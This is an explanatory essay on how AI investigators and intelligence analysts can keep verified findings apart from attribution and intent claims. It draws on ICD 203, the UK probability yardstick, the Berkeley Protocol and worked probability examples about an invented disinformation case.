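# Training AI investigators to separate verified findings from attribution and intent claims

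## What happened, who did it and what they meant

An AI investigator is a language model with search and reading tools that gathers evidence and writes a report of its findings. Most of its material is public, such as posts, images, company records and satellite pictures. Inquiries that rely on such material are called open-source investigations, and people ran them by hand long before language models could help. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of automated investigations. The systems in those studies write search queries, identify people and organisations in messy text, combine material from several sources and draft preliminary reports. Researchers have looked closely at how well these systems collect and analyse material, but much less at how they verify and report it.

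The reports contain three kinds of claim. A verified finding is a statement about what happened, or what a record shows, that a reader can check against preserved evidence. An attribution is a claim about who is responsible for an act. An intent claim is about what someone meant, knew or wanted. An ordinary sentence can easily combine all three: "The firm flooded social media with fake fire footage to swing the vote." Good evidence for one of these claims may give almost no support to the others.

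### One sentence taken apart

In an invented case, forty accounts on a social network all post one old video of a fire as if it were new, shortly before an election. An AI investigator concludes that a named firm runs the accounts and that it meant to sway the election.

To establish the finding about the posts and the video, the investigator needs a reliably dated earlier copy of the video and saved copies of the forty posts. Anyone with those files can repeat the comparison. Suppose the finding is 97% likely, with the other 3% covering errors such as a wrong date on the archived copy.

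Even for claims about what happened, it matters exactly what the evidence establishes. *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions*, written by staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS and published by the Reuters Institute, describes one such case. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video that appeared to show an Israeli strike on a street in Tajirish. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened. Some fact-checkers matched the buildings and called the footage genuine, while specialists in AI detection found odd blurring and a blast that moved people and motorcycles in unnatural ways. The strike on the street was therefore a verified finding, but whether the video showed it was still open.

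Attribution requires a link to whoever controls the accounts, which the forty posts do not contain. In *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) sort possible links into technical evidence (domain registrations, IP addresses, payments), behavioural evidence (who posts what, when and in what pattern) and contextual evidence (the content, its timing, the politics around it, the adversary's motives). A single indicator is rarely enough to identify who is responsible. They give the example of a Russian website with a registrant listed only as "Private Person", a server address shared with about 1,700 other sites, and free security certificates. Many innocent websites have these features. Smith and colleagues based their conclusion on the combination, and on the site's public association with Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Internet Research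 Agency. In the invented case, the equivalent might be an advertising account that the forty profiles share with the firm's own site. For illustration, the attribution might be 70% likely if the finding holds.

Attributions also vary in how specific they are. Smith and colleagues list four levels, from actors in a particular country to named individuals who work for a particular organisation on a government's behalf. An investigator can be nearly sure of the country and have very little idea of the individuals.

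Now suppose a leaked invoice proves that the firm ran the accounts. We still don't know why. The firm may have wanted advertising revenue, or served a client whose aims it never asked about, or failed to notice that the video was old. Choosing between these explanations takes evidence of what people thought and planned, such as a client's brief, internal messages, or a decision to show the posts only to voters in close districts. Debora Pfaff (2026) makes the same distinction in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, where she counts who, what, when and where among an analyst's basic questions and why among the more advanced ones. Say the intent claim is 60% likely if the firm ran the accounts.

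Asking who benefits is an unreliable way to identify who did something, because many parties benefit from almost any event. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adds that several countries often share the same priorities, and that some run "false flag" campaigns designed to look as though they serve another country's motives. The reasoning can also be circular, as when an investigator names the firm because it would want to sway the election, then concludes that it wanted to sway the election because it ran the accounts.

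An accusation states or implies that an identifiable person or body did something wrong. "Forty accounts reposted an old video" doesn't accuse anyone a reader could identify. "The firm ran them" is an accusation because the accounts deceived people, and adding the election motive makes it more serious. A writer can imply the same accusation by describing the accounts in one sentence and the firm in the next. This is why Smith and colleagues put a legal and ethical assessment alongside the evidence. The assessment covers whether assigning blame is proportionate, and it can lead to publishing no name even when the evidence is decent.

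### Multiplying the steps

Each probability in the example assumes that the step before it holds, so the probability that all of them hold is the product:

P(finding and attribution) = 0.97 × 0.70 ≈ 0.68

P(finding, attribution and intent) = 0.97 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 0.41

The finding plus the attribution is 68% likely. The full accusation is 41% likely, which means it is more likely false than true, although every step looked probable when taken alone. The remaining 59% divides up like this:

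| What is actually the case | Probability |
|---|---|
| The finding is wrong | 3% |
| The finding is right, but the firm did not run the accounts | 29% |
| The firm ran the accounts, with some other aim | 27% |
| The full accusation is true | 41% |

The calculation requires the 70% and the 60% to be conditional on the earlier steps being correct, but the steps need not be independent. If the investigator's 70% already allowed for the chance that the finding was wrong, multiplying it by 0.97 would count that doubt twice.

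Nobody knows such numbers to the nearest percent, but the result does not depend on much precision. If the intent claim were 75% likely instead of 60%, the full accusation would still be only just over 50% likely. For the accusation to be 80% likely, with the finding at 97%, the attribution and the intent claim would each have to be about 91% likely.

The finding that an event happened can also be wrong, and then any claims about who did it and why are wrong too. *LODESTONE* (2026) describes an AI system that investigates cyberattacks, along with tests on 22 cases in which no attack had taken place. The system wrongly described an attack in 15 of 44 reports (34%). The general-purpose agents in the comparison did so in 36% to 86% of their reports.

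### Likelihood, analytic confidence and calibration

The percentages so far are likelihoods, the stated probabilities that claims are true. Intelligence services attach standard words such as "likely" to ranges of these numbers. Analytic confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how solid the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are.

Two investigators might both estimate a 70% chance that the firm is responsible. One has a single tip from a source who has been right about seven times in ten. The other has hosting records, advertising accounts and posting schedules, all of which fit the firm well and one rival somewhat. A single new document could change the first investigator's estimate to almost any value, but would probably change the second's much less.

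Under Microsoft's definitions, a high-confidence assessment generally rests on high-quality information, but it "still carries a risk of being wrong". Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks enough quality or corroboration. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary, or there are serious concerns about the sources.

Specialists also confuse likelihood with confidence. Smith and colleagues include a comparison of scales that puts "likely" in the same row as "high confidence" and "unlikely" in the same row as "low confidence", and fits Microsoft's grades into those rows. An analyst using such a scale could not record a thoroughly documented judgment that the firm probably did *not* run the accounts, because that judgment combines a low likelihood of the firm's guilt with high confidence.

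Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. If a well-calibrated investigator rates a hundred attributions at 70%, about seventy should prove correct. Assessing calibration requires a record of many judgments, which a scoring rule can then turn into a grade.

A language model's stated confidence is therefore only as reliable as the model's record on that kind of question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age. Several treated the style of a passage as evidence about its writer, a small and mistaken step from finding to attribution. The models that made this error most severely reported confidence of 73% to 88%. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated or inversely related to accuracy.

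### True, supported or left open

A claim can be true without being supported. If the investigator names the firm on a hunch and a court later proves the hunch right, the original report still contained an unsupported assertion, meaning a definite claim that the available evidence did not establish. Readers of that report could not tell it from an equally confident hunch about an innocent firm.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tests for this without knowing the truth. Its experiments hide one needed piece of information from a model. A separate program then tries every permitted value for the missing piece and works out the correct answer under each. If the correct answer changes, the evidence was necessary, and a model that gave a definite answer without it made an unsupported claim, even if the answer happened to be correct. For the forty accounts, the missing piece might be the payment record.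 If one possible record points to the firm and another to a rival, then naming the firm without seeing the record is unsupported.

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, apply the distinction to logs of AI agents' actions. They treat a correct answer as a guess unless the linking record is there to support it. Unsupported claims can also spread from one agent to another. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a system in which one agent reported, with no visible search, that a scholar met a condition about seven talks, and the main agent then repeated the claim as if it had been confirmed. The annotators marked this as an error but allowed that the scholar might be the right answer.

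The investigator can abstain, which means declining to make a claim because the evidence does not settle it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) gives a usable rule, which is to abstain when the evidence is relevant but too ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting to support or refute the claim. The paper also counts a claim as refuted when a thorough search finds nothing to support it. That may be reasonable for claims about scientific consensus, but it would be a bad rule for attribution, because people who run covert accounts try to leave no evidence.

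When the established facts fit both the firm and a rival, abstention is the only answer that cannot be wrong. *DRNOISE* (2026) gives the argument in general form. Any rule that uses only those facts has the same input whichever of them did it, so it produces the same name in both cases and is wrong in one. Choosing at random does not help, because the probabilities of naming the firm and naming the rival cannot both be one.

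A vague sentence such as "Questions surround the firm's links to the accounts" looks cautious, but it makes no claim that evidence could overturn and still leaves the reader suspecting the firm. An abstention specifies what remains open: "The evidence does not settle whether the firm or a rival ran the accounts, but payment records could." In *Incident Investigations*, a series of cases of AI agents' activity on the public internet published by the nonprofit Transluce, some entries describe what the agents did and then add "Model and operator unknown." A broad claim need not be vague. "Someone in this country ran the accounts" is less precise than a name, but it can be definite, checkable and well supported.

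### What AI changes

People made unsupported accusations long before language models, but AI first increases the number of reports. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a single well-supported attribution of a cyberattack takes an analyst weeks, and AI agents could make attributions possible for many more incidents at a fraction of the cost. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had for the first time used AI to generate an intelligence report, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as produced by AI with no human involvement.

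The prose is also fluent whether the evidence is strong or weak. Pfaff warns that AI assessments "sound authoritative" and that analysts may give them too much weight. Steyvers and colleagues tested a similar effect in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), using models that are now old. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations raised the 301 participants' confidence in the AI's answers but didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

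Readers seldom open the sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a source it cited in about 1% of visits. These were everyday searches, and people might check an accusation more carefully. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of chatbot answers. Even with the most-clicked system, the click rate was only about 12%, and satisfaction stayed high. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that about 15% to 20% of the claims in chatbots' search answers traced back to no page the system had cited or retrieved, so readers had no source to open for those claims.

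Readers respond when they are told how well a claim is supported. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one designed to be more reliable than the other. The workers trusted the reliable answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons, and often preferred the weaker one because it was clearer or more practical. When the same pairs appeared with truthful notes on each answer's sourcing or gaps, the count rose to 165.

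## Intelligence standards for separating information from judgment

Intelligence analysts have much the same problem as AI investigators. They work from incomplete material, and the officials who act on their reports rarely see that material. In the United States, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which analysts know as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets the rules for these reports. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies.

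The directive grew out of the agencies' mistaken joint estimate in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States invaded the next year, and a search did not find the weapons. According to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released under the Freedom of Information Act, the estimate was one of several that stated levels of confidence without explaining them. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 in response to the estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001. The act requires a check on whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence" in their judgments. ODNI issued the first version of Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced it in January 2015.

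The 2015 version has five general standards, such as objectivity and independence from politics, and nine "tradecraft" standards on sourcing, argument and wording. Each agency must review its own reports against them, and ODNI evaluates hundreds more, according to *Objectivity*, a page on ODNI's archived website. Such reviews mean little unless different reviewers grade the same report alike, and researchers have since tested whether they do.

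### Information, assumptions and judgments

The directive requires analysts to make clear which of their statements are information, which are assumptions and which are judgments. Information is the underlying material, such as an intercepted message or a satellite picture. An assumption is something the analyst supposes in order to frame or support an argument. A judgment is a conclusion the analyst draws from the information, assumptions and analysis.

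These categories depend on how the analyst arrived at a claim, not on its subject. Attributions and intent claims are nearly always judgments, but claims about what happened can be judgments too. The Iraq estimate, for example, was wrong in its judgment that weapons existed. An AI investigator therefore could not follow the directive just by hedging claims about who acted and why, while stating everything else as fact.

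Evidence about intent can also be information. Suppose someone leaks a message, apparently from the firm's director, that describes a plan to sway the election. The investigator can report the words of the message as information. Whether the director wrote it, and whether the firm carried out the plan, are still judgments.

Analysts must state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it, or when it fills an important gap in the information. They must also explain what would happen to the judgment if the assumption proved wrong. For the invented case of the forty accounts, a passage that follows these rules might read:

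> Forty accounts posted the video in the week before the election. An archive holds a copy from four years earlier. The accounts share an advertising account with the firm's website. We assume only the firm uses that advertising account. We judge that the firm likely ran the forty accounts. We would withdraw this judgment if an outside agency uses the advertising account for several clients.

A reader who knows that an agency handles the firm's advertising can see where the argument fails. If the investigator had written only that "advertising records link the firm to the accounts", that reader would have had no reason to suspect that the claim rested on an assumption.

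Under the standard on sources, analysts should cite each source and describe whatever affects its quality, including its access to the facts, its motives, the age of its information and the possibility of deception. Deception is a serious possibility with the forty accounts, because a rival could have planted the advertising link to frame the firm. ODNI also encourages a short summary of how strong the sources are as a whole and which ones matter most to the main judgments. That would be useful in an AI-written report, which can contain fifty citations even when its attribution depends on one of them.

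In December 2024, ODNI added rules for citing public and commercial data, including data from AI-powered services, Federal News Network reported. The rules also cover how to assess a source's credibility and include an instruction for agencies to minimize sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, according to MeriTalk.

### The seven-step scale

Analysts must express likelihood with one of two sets of terms, which cover the same seven ranges. ODNI strongly discourages mixing the sets, and an analyst who mixes them must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. The last column below shows where the invented case falls on the scale.

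| Term | Equivalent term | Probability | The forty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | The full accusation, including the motive (41%) |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | The accounts posted an old video and the firm ran them (68%) |
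| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | The accounts posted an old video (97%) |

The scale works well for single claims but causes problems when a report builds one claim on another, because words can't be multiplied the way percentages can. In the example, the attribution (70%) and the intent claim (60%) are each "likely" on the scale, but the accusation that combines them (42%) is "unlikely".

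The ranges show how much the words leave open. Two "likely" steps in a row give a combined probability somewhere between these limits:

0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30 and 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64

The combined claim could therefore be unlikely, roughly even or likely, and a reader who has only the words cannot tell which. With three "likely" steps, the combined probability is between about 0.17 and 0.51, so the combined claim cannot be "likely". The directive has no rule for combining terms, so an AI investigator would have to calculate the combined probability before choosing a word.

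"Unlikely" also covers a very wide range of probabilities. In the example, all three explanations are "unlikely": the full accusation at 41%, someone else running the accounts at 29%, and the firm running them for some other reason at 27%. A reader who learns only that the full accusation is unlikely might think the firm has been largely cleared, when the accusation is still the most probable explanation. Writing that the firm likely ran the accounts, and then going through the possible motives with the evidence for each, would be more informative.

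It is unclear how often analysts consult the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it. Analysts mostly just wrote "likely" or "unlikely". The former analyst proposes four broader categories, arguing in part that nobody can estimate human behaviour to within five percentage points. That objection is overstated, since only the two end ranges are that narrow and the others span 10 to 25 points. The recollection about everyday practice is more worrying, though it comes from one person. If analysts use "likely" without the scale in mind, each may mean something different by it, and a language model that learns from their reports will learn the same loose usage.

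### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the firm likely ran the accounts" breaks this rule. A hurried reader may remember "high confidence" and forget "likely", or take the whole phrase to mean a probability of about 90%. To comply, an analyst could use two sentences: "The firm likely ran the accounts. We have high confidence in this judgment because the hosting, advertising and posting records come from separate sources and agree."

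The rule began with complaints from senior officials who could not understand such sentences. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts writing for the president's daily briefing to state likelihood and confidence separately. ODNI's 2015 directive extended the practice to all the agencies.

But the rule only governs where the words go, and agencies still disagreed about what a confidence level means. That disagreement is the main complaint in the National Intelligence University paper, which uses information up to April 2019. The 2007 directive had required confidence levels without defining them. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, and all of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose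 "moderate" for most reports. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, nearly four years after the directive that should have ended the confusion.

The 2015 directive lists factors that confidence may depend on, such as the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but it gives no criteria for telling high confidence from moderate. An AI investigator's training therefore has to grade likelihood and confidence differently. Graders can check a model's 70% judgments against what turned out to be true, but they need a definition of "moderate confidence" before they can grade it.

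A deeper difficulty is that likelihood and confidence depend on much of the same evidence. In the university paper's example, an analyst may sensibly write that one imaginary country, Sylvania, will probably invade another, Freedonia, and add that confidence in this judgment is moderate. It makes no sense to write that Sylvania will *almost certainly* invade and that confidence is low, because thin evidence cannot justify near-certainty. Likelihood and confidence can vary freely only towards the middle of the scale, as they did for the two investigators who both estimated 70%.

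In the 1950s, analysts used "confidence" to mean the margin of error around an estimated number, such as a Soviet production figure. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with using percentages to express the likelihood of a judgment and letters to rate the quality of its sources. It dropped the experiment, although this system arguably separated the two more cleanly than the one analysts use now.

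The paper sets out four options:

- **Reinforce** the present system, with one set of definitions for all the agencies and a trial that is allowed to fail before anyone makes it official.
- **Refine** the concept itself. Confidence levels came from statistics, where formulas stand behind them, and intelligence agencies borrowed the labels without the formulas.
- **Replace** confidence levels with some other way of conveying uncertainty.
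- **Do nothing.**

The paper puts the remedies to a survey vote of its readers, mostly other intelligence staff, and does not choose one itself. It does cast doubt on reinforcement, which would work only if the underlying concept were sound. Its evidence is mostly a history of guidance and complaints, which is better evidence that confusion has persisted than that any particular remedy would work.

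A well-known intent claim shows how the confusion can leave readers unsure what a judgment means. In December 2016 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged that Vladimir Putin and the Russian government "aspired" to help Donald Trump win the presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the split reflected proper analytic differences, but readers could not see those differences in the sentence itself. It had no term from the likelihood scale. Without shared criteria, readers also could not tell whether the NSA trusted a source less or applied a stricter standard.

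Eight and a half years later, the judgment was still in dispute. CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) focused on the "aspired" claim. The review found that a very compressed timeline and too much involvement by agency heads had impeded rigorous work on the most contentious judgment, TRT World reported. It still called the overall assessment defensible and found no reason to retract the claim about Putin's aims, according to The Japan Times (2025). ODNI has since gone much further and made an intent claim of its own, accusing the Obama administration of manufacturing a "Russia hoax".

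### Rival explanations and hard judgments

Analysts must also identify and assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when a major judgment is very uncertain. For each alternative, they should consider what it assumes, how likely it is and what new evidence would make it more or less likely. For the forty accounts, that means seriously considering whether the rival firm is responsible and working out what its payment records would look like if so.

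This standard was central to a 2026 dispute over an attribution. Some US officials posted abroad had reported unexplained symptoms, which became known as Havana syndrome. Intelligence assessments from 2023 and 2025 had found it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, according to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*. In June 2026 ODNI withdrew both assessments. In a memo to the agencies, it alleged that the assessments had excluded relevant intelligence and suppressed alternative analysis. It also alleged that the agencies had limited their intelligence collection to protect a conclusion that relied on a lack of evidence, KEYT reported.

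The complaint about missing evidence can be put in numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a foreign role starts at even odds, and that investigators would find evidence of it 90% of the time if it existed and never if it did not. When they search and find nothing, the probability of a foreign role falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

which is "very unlikely". If a more limited search would have found the evidence only 40% of the time, the same empty result leaves the probability at about 38%, or merely "unlikely". How far a failure to find evidence counts against an attribution depends on how good the search was, so a report that relies on such a failure needs to describe the search. An AI investigator could do this quite easily, since it can keep a log of every query it ran.

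None of this makes a foreign attack likely. Withdrawing a judgment only reopens the question. The memo also came from an outgoing director, Tulsi Gabbard, who had made the subject a priority. The directive gives critics useful grounds for objecting to an assessment, but it cannot guarantee that they are impartial either.

The eighth tradecraft standard requires analysts to commit to judgments even when they are uncertain. They should make the most accurate judgments they can from the available information, include every judgment useful to the reader, and not avoid hard ones "to minimize the risk of being wrong". The judgments should also be clear enough that someone can later check whether they were right. An investigator who writes that the firm "may have" been involved has failed this standard, even if every other sentence in the report has a good source.

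Abstaining can be unhelpful to an official, who has to decide something whether or not the evidence is complete and would usually prefer a rough likelihood to silence. "Roughly even chance" means a probability near 50%, so it can't stand in for "we don't know". If there are three equally plausible suspects, each has a probability of about 33%, and "roughly even" would be wrong for all of them. An investigator in that position can still satisfy the directive by stating what information is missing, explaining which records would supply it, and giving the likelihood of each explanation in the meantime. Doing so in public is more dangerous because the explanations include the names of real firms.

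### The British yardstick and recent revisions

British analysts have a similar scale. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the first version in the early 2000s, and the British agencies now use an updated version. The UK government describes it as a tool for explaining past events and predicting future ones, so it applies to attributions as well as forecasts.

UK intelligence analysts currently express probability using the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). According to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, published in March 2025, the yardstick has seven ranges, and analysts use the words for each range without the numbers because a figure such as 55% would look more precise than the evidence allows. A separate set of ratings covers analytical confidence. Analysts also do not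 use ambiguous conditional phrases such as "If X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgments without making clear what the judgment is.

Both the British and American scales call a 97% claim "almost certain" and a 68% claim "likely". But the British yardstick calls probabilities of roughly 40% to 50% a "realistic possibility", while the American scale calls anything up to 45% "unlikely". The full accusation against the firm, at 41%, is therefore "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The two phrases would leave most readers with quite different impressions of the firm. An AI investigator that learned from both countries' reports would need to state which scale it was using, and printing the number would be safer still, despite the British worry about precision.

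The yardstick accompanies a broader set of rules, PHIA's Common Analytical Standards. In these, PHIA (2025) asks for full references so that readers can audit assessments, and for a clear distinction between judgments based on information and those based on assumptions.

The American directive has changed less. ODNI's amendments in 2022 and 2023 concerned annual training for analysts and an ombudsman for complaints about analysis. Its January 2025 directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, refers readers to Directive 203 for analytic bias. ODNI has since announced updated guidance on analytic standards, to keep analysis rigorous when agencies use AI in their reports, but the announcement is one line in a list of accomplishments and gives no details. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list, still includes Directive 203, under a notice that all such policies are under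 review. As far as the public record goes, the seven-step scale of 2015 is still in force.

### Can an AI tool meet the standards?

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what a generative AI tool would have to do to satisfy the parts of the directive on separating information from judgment and on alternative explanations. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center.

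The tool would need to cite its sources so that an analyst could open them and reproduce the result, and to mark which words came directly from a source. It would also have to report facts without characterising them, which is harder than it sounds. McMahon's example is a surveillance report on someone suspected of espionage who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A summary that the suspect "drove evasively" is shorter, but it adds a claim about intent even though the driver may have been lost or drunk.

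McMahon would let the tool suggest that the driving looks like an attempt to shake off surveillance, provided that it lists the driving itself separately and cites a source on what such attempts look like. The analyst can then read that source and decide whether it fits the case. Later in the example, a second surveillance report shows that the suspect was not driving the car, so the tool must revise what it concluded from the driving. Changing the driver's name but keeping the word "evasively" would not be enough, because the claim about the suspect's intent depended on the suspect being the driver.

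For alternative explanations, the tool would have to offer a plausible rival to its main judgment, state what the rival assumes and explain why it is weaker. A model can easily satisfy this in form alone if it writes its conclusion first and then picks an alternative that is easy to refute. McMahon requires the alternative to be plausible, but somebody has to judge that, whereas a simple program can check whether a quotation matches its source.

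These are requirements for an experiment that McMahon recommends, and the paper reports no test results. McMahon thought AI tools might well be able to meet them. One further requirement, that a tool should explain how it reached its answer, deserves more suspicion than McMahon gives it. A language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced the answer. Analysts would do better to check the cited evidence than to rely on the model's explanation.

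McMahon insists that a human must own the analysis, and proposes an addition to Directive 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to still rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon supports this partly with studies of office workers, many of whom let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. McMahon also calls for training in how the technology works, a permanent group to monitor its effect on the standards, and an exercise in which experts imagine how an AI tool might contribute to a future intelligence failure.

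The proposal covers judgments but not the earlier processing of data, because analysts often cannot know whether an AI system sorted, translated or filtered the material before it reached them. This leaves a sizeable gap, since a system that decides which forty accounts an analyst sees has already shaped the attribution. A May 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief would extend the standards to an AI system's input data, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a particular model. The essay is also more hopeful about the analysis of alternatives, because software can now test many competing explanations that analysts never had time to examine.

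Practice has departed from McMahon's principle in at least one case. The CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report, disclosed in April 2026, reportedly involved no human, and it is hard to see whose independent judgment it contained. Even when an analyst signs a report, they need time to make its judgments their own. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, a September 2026 essay in the CIA's journal, Edmondson argues that digital systems that reward speed and easy reading gradually make it harder for analysts to hold off on a conclusion, usually without causing immediately noticeable errors.

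## Open-source practice and the threshold for accusing someone

Intelligence analysts write for a small circle of officials and can correct a mistake in private. Open-source investigators usually publish their work, so their readers include the people they accuse, and someone falsely accused can lose a job or a business before any correction appears. Human rights groups, journalists and UN bodies have developed detailed routines for checking public material. Courts and official inquiries have set rules on how much evidence is needed to name someone.

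The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* is the fullest guide to checking open-source material. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the University of California, Berkeley, for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. It divides the work into searching, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators repeat this cycle as discoveries raise new questions. OHCHR published the official edition in 2022, before AI could make convincing video, and some of its checks are now less conclusive than they were then.

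### Checking the fire video

An investigator working on the forty accounts would start by writing down the research question and sorting what they already have into facts, assumptions and unknowns. OHCHR also suggests deciding in advance what evidence would incriminate or exonerate the firm. Searches that pair the firm's name with the video will mostly turn up evidence against it, while a search for other companies that have used the same clip might clear it.

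Users and platforms remove posts, so the investigator saves the forty posts before checking them in depth. For evidence that may reach a court, OHCHR's minimum is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. Investigators should ideally also keep the video file, its metadata (such as the upload time and the uploader's ID), the surrounding comments, and a note of who saved the page and from which machine.

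The investigator then computes a hash, a short code that a program derives from the contents of a file. The investigator stores the original and analyzes only copies. If anyone later changes a single frame, the hash no longer matches, so a match shows that the file has stayed the same since the investigator computed the hash. It doesn't show whether the video was genuine when the account posted it, and someone who doctored the file before hashing it would still get a match. OHCHR therefore also wants a chain of custody, a log of everyone who has held the file and what they did with it.

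The investigator next searches for the original. OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online", because someone may have deleted an older copy or shared it only in private messages. In the fire case, a reliably dated copy from four years earlier proves that the footage was not new. If the search had found no older copy, the footage could still have been old.

Investigators work out where footage was filmed, a process called geolocation, by comparing the buildings, hills and roads in it with maps and satellite images. If a video shows a burning warehouse, a good match identifies the warehouse but not who set fire to it. Similarly, matching a rocket launch to a field shows where the rocket came from, but the investigator still needs evidence of which forces held the field that day.

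Fixing the time often depends on shadows. The height of the sun follows from the height of an object and the length of its shadow:

tan(sun's angle above the horizon) = object's height ÷ shadow's length

If a six-metre lamp post casts a six-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Together with the location and the direction of the shadow, that gives the time of day and narrows the date to about two days in the year. But the sun follows almost the same path every year, so an investigator cannot tell from shadows whether a fire happened this year or four years ago. To identify the year, the investigator needs something that changed, such as a shopfront, a billboard or a building that has since come down.

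Independent corroboration is much stronger evidence than repetition. Suppose a witness is four times as likely to report a fire if it happened as if it didn't, and the investigator starts at even odds. One report raises the probability to 80%. A second, independent report makes the odds 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second witness only repeated the first, the probability stays at 80%. OHCHR warns about such circular reporting, which is easy to miss online. Thirty news articles may all rest on one post, and an AI investigator that counts them as thirty sources will be far too confident in the claim.

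Linking an account to a person is harder. Two profiles on different sites may share a username because one person owns both, because the name is common, or because someone copied it to impersonate the owner. A match is a good reason to look for stronger links, such as a recovery email address or a photograph that appears nowhere else. OHCHR is especially cautious about recognising people from their faces or the way they walk, which it considers work for forensic experts. Investigators can often authenticate a video without knowing who posted it, and the forty posts can be a verified finding even if nobody identifies the people behind them.

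Throughout, the investigator records search terms, search engines and the route to each useful page. OHCHR doesn't expect anyone to save every search result, but it does want a record of the names and versions of automated monitoring tools and what the investigator typed into them. For an AI investigator, the equivalent is the model version and the prompts. The final report should include evidence in the accused's favour, mark which passages are the investigator's own judgment, and identify gaps that could change the findings. It should also avoid emotive language, so "flooded social media" would have to become "posted the video 40 times".

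### When the location matches but the footage is fake

Investigators used to assume that footage was more likely to be real if they could work out where it was filmed, because few forgers could reproduce a real street accurately. WITNESS staff, in the Reuters Institute article that discusses the disputed Tajirish video, argue that generative AI has undermined this assumption. When they wrote, video models still struggled to invent a street that would hold up under close comparison with the real one. But a forger can use AI tools to add an explosion, a crowd or a uniform to genuine footage, and the buildings will still match the map.

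Experienced organisations have already made this mistake. The article lists a video of Israel's strike on Evin Prison in Iran among the convincing fabrications of real events, and major international newsrooms had validated it. As in Tajirish, the strike itself was real. But even when satellite pictures and witnesses confirm an event, details visible only in doubtful footage remain unverified, and attribution often depends on such details, for example a badge on a soldier's sleeve.

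Software that claims to detect AI-made media is of limited help. Public tools often give a bare "real" or "fake" without an explanation that an investigator could check, and they perform poorly on the compressed, grainy video that people actually share.

Language models can make matters worse when investigators use them for verification. In one WITNESS test, staff took a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025, used AI to restore the building, and added a timestamp of 10:45 on 15 October 2025. Google's Gemini judged that the shadows and street activity fitted the timestamp, but it didn't check the image against outside information about the building. It identified the problem only when staff asked whether the photo showed the building as it currently looked.

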